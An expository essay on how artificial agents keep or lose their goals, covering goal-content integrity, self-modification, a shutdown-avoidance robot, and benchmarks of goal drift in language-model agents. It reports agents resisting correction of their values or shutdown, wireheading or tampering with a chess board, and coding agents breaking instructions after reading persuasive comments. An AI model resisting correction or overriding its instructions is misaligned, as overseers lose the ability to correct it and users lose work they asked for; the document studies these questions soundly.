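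New information can disturb this coherence. When Bobby learns a fact, it revises its strong beliefs and then drops intentions that no longer fit them. If it learns that it has no money, it drops the shopping trip, then the belief that it will have food, and then the plan to cook. When the planner adds a new intention, the database may drop older intentions to make room for it, but may not change a strong belief. Otherwise, Bobby could adopt an intention to buy something it can't afford by changing its belief about how much money it has. Van Zee and colleagues set out general rules for such revisions and prove which methods satisfy them.

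This account of commitment is more practical than one based on persistent goals, because a designer can use it to decide what to do when one of a robot's ten errands becomes impossible. But a pair such as (drive to Mill Lane, two o'clock) doesn't include the purpose of the trip. If the customer cancels, the robot's intentions remain coherent because it can still drive there, so it makes the trip anyway.

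A designer could make the customer's order a condition of the action. Van Zee and colleagues give a similar example, in which Bobby plans a dinner on the assumption that friends are coming and drops the plan if it learns that they aren't. The robot can use such a condition to determine when to stop, but not what else to do. If the bridge is closed, the database removes the drive across it, and none of the remaining entries record that the robot was crossing to deliver a parcel. The planner has to store that purpose to find another route.

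Coherence also doesn't show whether an action is worth doing. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food and then cleaning equipment but can't afford both. It has time to rob a bank in between, which would make both purchases possible. Van Zee and colleagues point out that the database may then imply that Bobby will rob the bank, even if Bobby would like to avoid this by any means.

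## Would an agent protect its purpose from changes to itself?

A robot that could rewrite its own program could change its rules for keeping and dropping goals, or replace its goal of delivering parcels with a different one. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would try to protect their goals from such changes. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that a system will have unless its designers counteract it.

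### Why an agent would keep its values

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes much the same argument and calls the result *goal-content integrity*. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent compares possible futures by the values it has now.
2. What it does in the future will depend on the values it has then.
3. A future version with different values will usually do less for the present ones.

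So the agent usually has a reason to prevent changes to its values.

Suppose a machine values only stamps. If its values stay the same, it will make 10 stamps. If they change so that it values only coins, it will make 100 coins and, as a by-product, 2 stamps. After the change, it would prefer the future with the coins, but it has to choose before the change, while it still values only stamps. By its present values, staying the same is worth 10 and changing is worth 2.

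The argument doesn't assume that the machine wants to survive. Bostrom thinks that goals may matter more than survival to software that can copy itself, since it could let one copy perish if another kept pursuing the same goal. The argument also applies only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent will change its other goals when that serves its final ones, as when a stamp machine runs out of paper and switches from printing to buying more.

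### Three ways to judge a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues tested the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In one of their examples, a program plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score of 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action.

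Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent. In slightly simplified notation, they value an action $a$ as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Hedonistic:}\quad Q^{\pi}(h,a)&=\mathbb{E}\left[u_{\text{new}}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}(h')\right]\\ \text{Ignorant:}\quad Q^{\pi}_{\text{now}}(h,a)&=\mathbb{E}\left[u_{\text{now}}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi}_{\text{now}}(h')\right]\\ \text{Realistic:}\quad Q_{\text{now}}(h,a)&=\mathbb{E}\left[u_{\text{now}}(h')+\gamma V^{\pi_{\text{new}}}_{\text{now}}(h')\right]\end{aligned}$$

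Here $h$ is the history so far and $h'$ is the history one step later. $V$ is the value of everything that follows, and $\gamma$ discounts it. The action may leave the agent with a new utility function, $u_{\text{new}}$, and therefore a new policy, $\pi_{\text{new}}$. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the values it will have at that step. The other two agents judge every step by their present values, but only the realistic agent takes into account that changing its values will change what it does.

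The stamp machine would compare its options differently in each case:

| Agent | What it expects after the change | Score if unchanged | Score if changed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 coins, which it will then value | 10 | 100 | Change |
| Ignorant | 10 stamps, as before | 10 | 10 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 2 stamps, and coins it doesn't value | 10 | 2 | Stay the same |

A hedonistic agent could do even better by adopting values that give the highest possible score to everything. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always an optimal choice for it. The chess program would type the command and stop trying to win at chess. In the worst case, it would act only to survive so that it could keep receiving perfect scores.

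The ignorant machine has no reason to either change or keep its values, because it expects to go on making stamps whatever it does to itself. It might therefore change its values by accident and end up making 2 stamps.

The realistic machine behaves as Omohundro and Bostrom predict. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original values. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its calculations. Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. The later proof holds however the agent breaks ties.

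The result assumes that the agent knows which of its actions would change it, and how. The agent also protects only its utility function, so a realistic chess program might still tamper with the board to make it show a win. If the agent's original values were wrong, it would resist its designers' attempts to correct them. If the designers meant it to learn better values over time, it might switch off the learning.

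### Is it irrational to let a goal go?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that it may not be irrational for an agent to give up a goal, even when it foresees the effects of the change. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but argue that rationality about means only requires an agent to pursue the goals it has. Before the agent gives up a goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it, and afterwards the goal is no longer its own.

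A critic in an online discussion of the paper replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight. On Southan, Ward and Semler's account, she can leave the button alone without being irrational on either day. The critic objects that when she decides whether to press it, she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one without pressing, so keeping the goal is a means to achieving it, just as buying paint is.

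Southan, Ward and Semler reply that a goal is an exception to the usual rule about means, because Marian will never fail at a goal while she has it. This fits some desires. Someone who wants cake on Monday may not mind losing her appetite by Tuesday, if she wanted cake only for as long as she felt like eating it. It doesn't fit Marian if what she wants is for the wall to be blue. A realistic agent with her goal would press the button, because it judges Tuesday's wall by the values it has on Monday.

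The disagreement is therefore partly about what it takes to have a goal. Southan also accepts that an AI system might protect its goals for other reasons, such as caring about them the way people care about their deepest values.

### When a change serves the agent's present values

There are exceptions to the premise that an agent with altered values will serve its present values less well. Omohundro (2009) gave three in *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk on his paper. An agent could value having a particular utility function stored inside it, and would then have to install that function. If storing its values took up a lot of memory, it might delete parts that it never expected to use. It could also deter an enemy by giving itself a desire for revenge and letting the enemy see it. Carrying out the revenge might leave the agent worse off, but the agent would never have to do so if the deterrent worked.

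Bostrom adds that an agent may lose good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word. It could solve this by adopting a final goal of honouring its past commitments and letting others inspect its program. Kavka's billionaire forbids a similar trick, since an agent that could give itself a desire to drink the toxin would have no trouble intending to drink it.

Other people may also have preferences about what the agent values. Suppose the stamp machine values its owner's approval as much as 20 stamps, and its owner wants it to make coins. By its present values, changing is then worth 2 + 20 = 22 stamps, and staying the same is worth 10. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that even if surviving would help an agent achieve one of its goals, surviving might not help with the whole set. Similarly, an agent's reason to protect one goal can be weaker than the reasons its other goals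 give it to let that goal change.

People sometimes choose to change their own values. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that she may already want to be a person who loves someone in that way, or she may want to be a parent and accept that this will change her values.

A designer can also remove the reason to resist change. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a simulated robot whose route to a target crosses a tile where it may receive a request to shut down. The robot can refuse the request, or it can first make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose going straight to the target and refusing any request is worth 10 to the robot, making the detour is worth 9, and going straight but accepting any request is worth 5, because the robot may be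 shut down before it arrives. The robot will refuse, and if its designer forbids refusal, it will make the detour.

Hudson's method rewards the robot as soon as it chooses an action, and the robot ignores all later rewards. The reward is the value the action would have under the original goal if the robot refused requests, plus a small bonus for accepting them. With a bonus of 0.5, going straight to the target and accepting earns 10.5, while refusing earns 10 and the detour earns at most 9.5. The robot has no future reward to protect, so it goes straight to the target and accepts.

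Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't itself place value on which goals the agent has. But the method discourages the robot from blocking requests only if blocking them takes some effort, so designers would have to make sure that it always does. Hudson also cites growing evidence that some trained language models act to avoid having their goals changed.

### When the goal no longer fits the world

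An agent can also become unable to pursue a goal that nobody has changed. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not mention atoms. The agent still has its old goal but can't tell which states of the world would satisfy it.

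Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensations, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. But the agent might then manipulate its sensors rather than heat the room. De Blanc looks for a way to translate the goal instead.

His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions.

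De Blanc's program matches the places in the new model to those in the old one. It searches for translations in both directions that let each model predict, as nearly as possible, the same movements and observations as the other. A place in the new corridor then gets the average score of the old places that it corresponds to:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{o}\phi(o\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

Here $\phi(o\mid s)$ is the probability that the translation matches the new place $s$ to the old place $o$.

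In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the agent should still stand at the right end. It matched the new middle place to each of the two old inner places with a probability of about a half. If the original goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the agent would now get full marks for standing there and about half marks for standing in the middle. It is unclear whether that is the same goal, because the original goal did not cover a middle place.

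De Blanc calls this method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. The problem also raises a difficulty for the argument about stamps and coins, which assumes that the agent scores every future by its present values. If those values apply only to things in the old model, the agent can't use them to score the new futures or decide which translation to protect. As with Junker's nurse, whose plan became more abstract, it would help to know why the agent had the goal. If the point of controlling the temperature was to keep people comfortable, its designers could check a translation by asking the people in the room.

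### The Russian who bound his older self

An agent also has as much reason to protect values it acquires later as it had to protect its original ones. After the stamp machine has changed, it judges futures by how many coins they contain, so it has just as good a reason to resist being changed back. The argument explains why an agent would try to control its later self, but not whether the later self should go along with this.

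In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise never to agree, even if he changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost these ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document.

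Usually, someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit allows that a smoker who has made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes may be unable to release her by begging for one, because addiction clouds his judgement. But the older Russian is thinking clearly, and he asks for release because his values have changed, not because of an ordinary temptation.

Parfit suggests that the man's wife may still feel bound by her promise, because she made it to someone else. On the view of identity that he favours, what matters in a person's survival is the psychological connections between different times, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. When these connections become very weak, it can be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self, just as historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England. Only the young man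 could then have released the wife from her promise, and he no longer exists.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) accepts this view for the sake of argument and turns it against the young man. Parfit also finds it plausible that people's promises can bind only their present selves. If the older Russian is a different self, the young one was giving away somebody else's inheritance, and if he is the same self, he can release his wife from her promise. Beck adds that she has probably changed over the years too, in which case her promise may no longer bind her. Even her marriage would be in doubt, since the two selves who exchanged vows may no longer exist.

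Beck also points out that the husband has kept many of his memories, traits and projects. His wife made her promise to the whole man and not just to the socialist in him, so he may still have some right to release her from it.

If she refuses, the peasants get the land and the young man's goal is achieved. But her husband has not persisted in his purpose, because it no longer guides anything he does, and it is achieved against his wishes only through the document and his wife's loyalty. She may have good reasons to refuse, for instance if the peasants have borrowed money expecting the land, but those reasons would be just as good if he had never been a socialist.

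It also matters why he changed his mind. He may have come to enjoy the thought of being rich, which is what he feared when he was young. Or he may have seen a neighbour give land away and watched the peasants lose it to moneylenders within a year. In that case his youthful concern for the peasants would be a reason to revoke the document, and keeping the promise would defeat the purpose it was meant to protect. He would have done better to ask his wife to refuse unless he gave her a reason he would have accepted on the day he signed.

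## Do language-model agents keep to their goals?

An agent can stop pursuing a goal that nobody has changed. A language-model agent's goal is usually a line of text in its instructions, and that line stays the same however the agent behaves.

Suppose a traveller tells an AI assistant that her cello is in the boot of a taxi. Later she writes that she has arrived. The assistant could fail her in several ways:

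- *Lost information*: the message about the cello is no longer in the text the model receives.
- *Missed occasion*: the message is there, but the assistant doesn't connect it with her arrival.
- *False alarm*: the assistant tells her to fetch the cello after she has said that she is holding it.
- *Overridden priority*: the assistant makes the connection but gives more weight to something else, such as her request for very short answers.

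Three of these failures look the same to the traveller, who simply gets no reminder. Researchers need specially designed experiments to tell them apart.

### Recalling a fact and acting on it

The cello example comes from *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which based it on a real mishap of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. The test has 1,265 tasks. In each one, the user mentions a fact or a personal rule early in a conversation, usually without asking for a reminder, and then talks about other things. The last message is harmless by itself but creates a risk when combined with the earlier one. The model passes if it warns the user.

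The tasks cover misplaced objects, deadlines, users' own rules, interrupted jobs and temporary shortcuts in software, such as switching off a security check for testing. Zhang and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model could solve it given just the two crucial messages and the last message alone did not prompt the warning.

They also wrote 440 recall questions, such as where the cello is, and put them at the end of the same conversations. GPT-4o answered at least 98 per cent of these correctly in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. Its rate of unprompted warnings fell from over 90 per cent in the shortest conversations to under 40 per cent in the longest. The rate for a version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering fell from 96 to 44 per cent.

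The models therefore had the information and could find it when someone asked. But a recall question also contains cues about what to look for, while "I've arrived" shares no words with the message about the cello. In the tasks about users' rules, the last message tends to repeat words from the rule, and the rate of warnings stayed at about 90 per cent even at 100,000 tokens.

The same difficulty affects some external memories. Many of them search for stored text that resembles the latest message, which is little help when the text the agent needs doesn't resemble it. GPT-4.1 got 60 per cent of all the tasks right with the whole conversation in context, and 52 per cent when it relied on this kind of search. A system that always kept a short list of important facts in context got 62 per cent.

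It is less clear that these models failed to keep a goal, because the traveller never asked for a reminder and the assistant may not have had anything like an intention to give one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a request to be warned, without revealing what would later make the warning necessary. The request raised GPT-4.1's success with misplaced objects and similar changes from 57 to 100 per cent in conversations of ordinary length, and from 32 to 81 per cent at 40,000 tokens. Many of the original misses therefore occurred because the model did not see that it would have something to do later. The 19 per cent of cases that GPT-4.1 still missed at 40,000 tokens are better evidence that models drop goals they have accepted.

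The models gave the warning less often when they had other work to do. GPT-4.1's warning rate across all the tasks fell from 73 to 37 per cent when the last message also contained an unrelated request. In a separate experiment, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had to solve a competition mathematics problem between the two crucial messages. It gave the warning about 76 per cent of the time after its shortest solutions and about 40 per cent of the time after its longest.

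Among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the model gave the warning after 47 per cent of the correct ones and 38 per cent of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that failed attempts use up more of the model's capacity to attend to anything else. Alternatively, failed attempts may leave more confusing text for the model to read, which would also make the warning less likely.

### Knowing when to say nothing

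When the last message contained no other request, GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, gave 98 per cent of the warnings users needed. Zhang and colleagues also wrote 289 tasks in which a warning would be wrong, usually because the user had already dealt with the risk. GPT-5.2 gave no warning in only 44 per cent of these.

The two figures need to be read together, because an assistant that always warned or never warned would score 100 per cent on one measure and 0 on the other, for an average of 50. GPT-5.2's average is 71. GPT-4o gave 63 per cent of the necessary warnings and stayed silent in 83 per cent of the other cases, for an average of 73. By this measure, GPT-5.2 was no better than GPT-4o at telling when a warning was needed and was mainly more willing to warn. The comparison is rough because the tasks that call for silence cover only three of the five kinds of situation.

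GPT-5.2 warned readily even with reasoning switched off. It gave 90 per cent of the necessary warnings and stayed silent in 43 per cent of the cases that needed no warning. Reasoning helped it notice risks but hardly affected how often it warned about risks that had passed.

These tasks resemble the test in which someone else completes an agent's goal. If the traveller already has her cello, an assistant meant to protect it has nothing left to do. An assistant in doubt would have good reason to give an extra warning, because a needless reminder is a small nuisance and a lost cello is a disaster, but here the conversation has removed the doubt. The recall questions are about the original fact, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-5.2 overlooked the later news or took account of it and warned the user anyway.

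### A week of errands

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a board game psychologists use to study how well people remember errands. An agent goes through seven simulated days in 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three ordinary activities. It can also choose actions from a menu that mixes real errands with decoys.

Some of the 81 scored errands are due at a certain time, and others when something happens. The agent can't see the clock, its email or nine other sources of information unless it checks them. Eleven messages during the week cancel, change or reschedule errands.

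Liu and Gabriel score the agent as follows:

$$\text{Set-F1}=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of due actions the agent chose, $FP$ is the number of actions it chose that were not due, and $FN$ is the number of due actions it left out. Suppose three of the eight actions on a menu are due, and the agent chooses two due actions and one decoy. It scores 4/6, or 67 per cent. If it chose all eight, it would include all three due actions but score only 6/11, or 55 per cent.

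The abstract gives the best score as 65.1 per cent, for an agent running on GPT-5.4. In the tables, 65.1 is the average score across eight models, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1.

The models got this average when they could turn on a periodic prompt that suggested checking for news but didn't reveal any. Liu and Gabriel also tried automatic prompts and a to-do ledger that the agent rewrote at every step.

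| Aid | Average score | False alarms by all eight models | Success with errands announced on an earlier day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 199 | 45% |
| To-do ledger | 62.8% | 134 | 38% |
| Prompts the agent can switch on | 65.1% | 178 | 50% |
| Automatic prompt every hour | 56.6% | 422 | 32% |
| Automatic prompt every half hour | 57.8% | 489 | 36% |

Much of the apparent advantage of optional prompts over the other aids comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42 to 72 per cent with them. Without that model, the average score is 62.6 per cent with no aid, 64.1 with optional prompts and 65.0 with the ledger. Each model went through the same week only once with each aid, so small differences may be due to chance.

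The ledger made agents less likely to act at the wrong time. It raised the scores of six models and lowered those of the two that had done best without it. It may have been a poor aid for distant errands because it could hold only five items, and agents were told to keep the most urgent. But the difference in the last column between the ledger and no aid is four errands out of 56.

When prompts came automatically every half hour, agents completed 60 per cent of the errands that required them to check the clock, compared with 55 per cent when prompts were optional. But they also chose far more actions that were not due.

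Errands that depended on the other hidden sources were much harder. Agents completed 10 per cent of them with optional prompts and 16 per cent with prompts every half hour. In one run, GPT-5.4 failed to act on a library hold because it never checked for news of it, though it may have remembered the errand. Checking more often was not enough. When three specialist agents advised a coordinator, they made 1,661 checks across the eight models, compared with 106 by unaided agents, but completed only 5 per cent of these errands.

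*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested other models on the same week. Without a memory system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 52 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 46. Letting Haiku search its past observations reduced the errands it missed from 46 to 37 per cent, but its false-alarm rate rose from 58 to 75 per cent and its overall score barely changed. A system that stored intentions separately raised the score to 73.

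### Instructions that stay in view

A model can also neglect an instruction it has just received. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave 90 writing tasks to three models, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The tasks came with rules that a program could check, such as using only capital letters. The models followed 86 to 89 per cent of the rules when writing was their only task. Mittal then added trivia questions, arithmetic problems or an article to summarise. Compliance fell in every case, by 1 to 20 percentage points, and the largest drops came when five arithmetic problems were added.

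The rule was in the prompt throughout, so the models still had access to it. Their failure resembles that of the adults who ignored a plus sign even though its meaning was written on the table beside them.

Compliance fell more for some rules than for others. With one arithmetic problem added, DeepSeek's compliance with an instruction to end on an exact phrase dropped by 50 points, although this figure rests on only six different prompts. Compliance with rules against using certain words hardly fell in any of the models. Mittal points out that a model can apply a ban at every word it writes, whereas it can only produce a closing phrase at the end.

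A prompt that put the rule under a prominent heading and ended with a reminder raised compliance to between 90 and 100 per cent. But it also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do. Mittal made a fairer comparison in another experiment, which used up to five rules at once and varied only whether the prompt ended with a reminder. The reminder raised compliance by an average of only 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model, and sometimes lowered it.

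### Knowing the right move and making another

Researchers sometimes call failures like these a gap between knowing and doing. Their evidence for the "knowing" half varies a great deal.

*PaperGuide* (2026) uses a simple game to test whether a model acts on its own reasoning. The model has to work out scores for three options and then choose the best. When the small model Qwen 2.5-7B worked out the best option correctly, it chose that option only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for choosing at random. This is a clear case of failing to act on available information, because the answer was in the model's own reasoning. However, the model got the reasoning right on only 14 per cent of the steps.

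*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) examines the internal activity of the same model as it reads descriptions of medical cases. A simple classifier trained on this activity ranked dangerous cases above harmless ones 98.2 per cent of the time. In its answers, the model identified only 45.1 per cent of the dangers. The paper treats the 53-point difference as the size of the gap, but the two percentages measure different things. The classifier's result also shows only that a trained program could extract the information, and the model may never have had a way of using it.

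In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate wrong beliefs, wrong preferences and failures to act on either. They had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They estimated from its internal activity where it took itself to be, and from its past choices how much it valued each position. They then measured how far its chosen action $a$ fell short of the best one:

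$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here $T(s,a)$ is the position that action $a$ leads to from position $s$, and $g$ is the estimated value of that position. The averages allow for uncertainty about where the model believes it is. If $R$ is zero, the action fits the model's estimated beliefs and values, even if these are wrong.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The estimates of its position became less precise after reasoning, so better knowledge of where it was does not explain the smaller gap. But the estimated values predicted only 45 per cent of its moves on new cases, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. Some of the remaining gap may therefore reflect errors in estimating what the model preferred.

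In three cases the model walked into a wall, although it answered correctly when Okcu and colleagues asked in a separate run whether that direction was blocked. Luria's patient similarly said, as the light came on, that he must raise his hand, and didn't raise it. But the model is closer to the healthy adults who could state a rule when someone asked, because it didn't give its answer while it was moving.

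### Arguments for a different goal

An agent can also act promptly on its goal at first and then drift from it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, the study that most later work on goal drift builds on. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. The agents then received news articles and emails that argued for the other goal, but none ordered them to switch.

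The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent put into the right stocks with this pressure than without it. If it invested 80 per cent correctly without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2.

When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 after 30 quarters, and agents told to cut emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37. Drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one. This makes the first result harder to interpret, because a human manager told to maximise profits who then received worried letters about pollution might reasonably suppose that the owners would want a compromise.

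Arike and colleagues also set a harder task. The agent first had to pursue profits as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions. It then had to notice when the fund reached a certain size and switch to cutting emissions, which included selling the polluting stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch, in 240 runs. But in the hardest version, with 64 quarters of pursuing profits and pressure to continue, it often failed to sell the polluting stocks, scoring 0.72 out of 1 for drift through inaction.

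At the end of each run, the experimenters asked the agent to state the goal it was "generally following". Agents that drifted more were also more likely to name the wrong goal or a mixture of the right and wrong ones. People with goal neglect, by contrast, can state the rule they are ignoring. But the question could be read as asking what the agent had been doing, so an agent that gave a wrong or mixed answer might still have been able to quote its instructions.

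To find out why the agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. In a second experiment, they kept the agent's stocks but deleted the record of how it had acquired them, and drift no longer grew with the length of the profit-seeking phase. The agents seem to have been continuing their own earlier pattern of behaviour. Results from a third experiment, in which the record showed the agent answering with nonsense, were consistent with this explanation but mostly not statistically significant.

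### Taking over a weaker agent's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Their score is simpler and, if the fund has no spare cash, equals the share of its money in the wrong stocks. The newer models kept to the goal of profit almost perfectly through 30 quarters of pressure, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted.

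Menon and colleagues then had each model take over a fund from GPT-4o mini after 30 quarters, with a full record of that agent's actions. The instructions still gave profit as the goal. Qwen and the standard version of Gemini continued the drift, although both had resisted the same pressure when they managed the fund from the start. Claude and Gemini did better with reasoning and usually recognised the right goal, but they struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. All the models took over from the same run of GPT-4o mini, so a different record might have had a different effect.

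When the task also included a change of goal after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the new goal and put new money into the right stocks, but kept their old holdings, although they were instructed to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini had trouble recovering from GPT-4o mini's drift.

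The record seems to work like a second note about the agent's goal. Leonard Shelby can't tell which of his notes still apply, and these agents have one text that states the goal and a much longer one that shows somebody pursuing a different goal. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues changed the stated goal from profit to emissions halfway through, without announcing it. Qwen and the standard version of Claude kept pursuing profit, as their own record showed them doing. Whether this is drift is debatable, because the agents disobeyed their current instructions but kept to a goal they had pursued for 15 quarters.

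Keeping to a goal when the earlier actions on record don't serve it is also a different ability from choosing the right instruction when two conflict. Gemini usually followed the user when the user's first message contradicted the system prompt, although it had reliably switched goals in the experiment with the unannounced change. Qwen followed the system prompt more often than Gemini did, but was among the models most prone to continue GPT-4o mini's drift.

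The record had less influence in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while it faced pressure from messages and deaths in the queue to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen showed much remaining drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may explain this. An agent can put a whole queue in order in one step, but it has to sell off badly chosen stocks.

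### When the goal conflicts with a model's values

People are more likely to abandon an instruction they dislike, and something similar seems to be true of models. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a series of 12 programming requests. The agent had a standing instruction to favour one value over another, for instance to export user records with personal details included because this made the data more useful. Comments in the code argued for the opposite. Other runs reversed the instruction and the comments, and some had no comments. There were ten runs of each version.

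GPT-5 mini never broke the instruction to export full records when the code had no comments favouring privacy, but broke it almost every time when such comments were present. It hardly ever broke the reverse instruction to protect privacy. Another instruction told agents to save time by skipping a security check. When the code had comments opposing this, GPT-5 mini's violation rate rose from zero at first to 100 per cent by the ninth request. Haiku and Grok mostly kept to that instruction, although Haiku did break instructions when the conflict was between usefulness and privacy, or between convenience and security.

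Grok drifted in the opposite direction on privacy. It was instructed to remove personal details, but after reading complaints in the comments that this made the data less useful, it began exporting full records, sometimes telling the user so. A second model, which checked the transcripts for deliberate violations, judged these exports to be deliberate. In some runs without comments, the agents failed to put passwords into the code as instructed. The second model found no deliberate violations in those runs, so the failures may have been mistakes.

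This is good evidence that the models ranked one value above another, but it is less clear that they were wrong to depart from their instructions. One comment came from a supposed security reviewer, who had found passwords in the code and forbade anyone to add more. A human programmer who read this would have a good reason to reconsider. But anyone with access to the code could have written the comment, and the agent had no way to check. The best response might have been to stop and ask. Saebo and colleagues counted refusals as neither obeying nor breaking the instruction.

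The comparison between directions also has a weakness, because it is hard to write equally persuasive arguments for both sides. For example, a warning about a legal investigation is more alarming than a complaint about lost accuracy. A fixed preference for security doesn't by itself explain why GPT-5 mini changed gradually, since it should have affected the agent's response to the first request. Both the arguments and the record of the agent's own violations accumulated, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

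### Telling the failures apart

Few of these experiments test for lost information, because the goal usually stayed in the text that the model received. On longer tasks, the conversation can outgrow the context window. The software running the agent then often replaces earlier parts with a summary, which may omit the goal. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites a paper by Shiyang Chen on how this process, called compaction, can erase safety constraints.

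TriggerBench is the best of these tests for telling whether an agent lost the information or missed the occasion to use it, because it includes a recall question about the same fact in the same conversation. PM-Bench has no matching recall questions, so if an agent fails to do on Thursday what it agreed to do on Tuesday, the score doesn't show whether the agent could still have described the errand. PM-Bench is better at identifying false alarms, including attempts to carry out cancelled errands.

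Overridden priorities are easiest to identify when an agent explains its choice, as Grok sometimes did, or when it breaks an instruction much more readily than the reverse instruction. Drift in the investment fund is more ambiguous. An agent that keeps the wrong stocks may have failed to notice that it should sell them, may have read its instructions differently, or may be repeating what is in its record. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that drift is hard to detect as it happens because it builds up from actions that each look plausible.

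The rates may also be out of date. The newest models in TriggerBench and PM-Bench were GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the newest in the goal drift studies was GPT-5.1. Much can change between generations. In Menon and colleagues' study, nearly all the newer models resisted pressure that had made older ones drift.

Experimenters could learn more by questioning a copy of the agent, so that the original never sees the questions and can't be affected by them. They can copy the text in a language-model agent's context just before it acts, and ask the copy what its goal is, whether the goal is already complete and whether the next action would serve it. If the copy can't state the goal, the information is lost. If it states the goal but doesn't see that the moment to act has come, the original is about to miss that moment too. If the copy answers everything correctly but the original does something else,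 the original probably hasn't forgotten the goal or failed to recognise the moment to act.

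## What would make an artificial agent purposive rather than merely always running?

Many of the agents in these experiments failed while they could still see their goal, so storing more text for longer would not have helped them much. When developers call an agent "persistent", they usually mean that something in it lasts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns that a saved conversation, a memory of past events, a task that can resume, a learned skill and a lasting permission are not interchangeable. Each of them can outlast the purpose it served, and so can a program that never stops running.

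### What lasts in an always-on system

A *process* is a running program. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* contrasts it with an agent: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An operating system can limit a process's memory or end it, but the concept of a process doesn't include what the program is for or whether continuing is worthwhile, so a process that checks a folder for invoices will keep checking after the company has closed.

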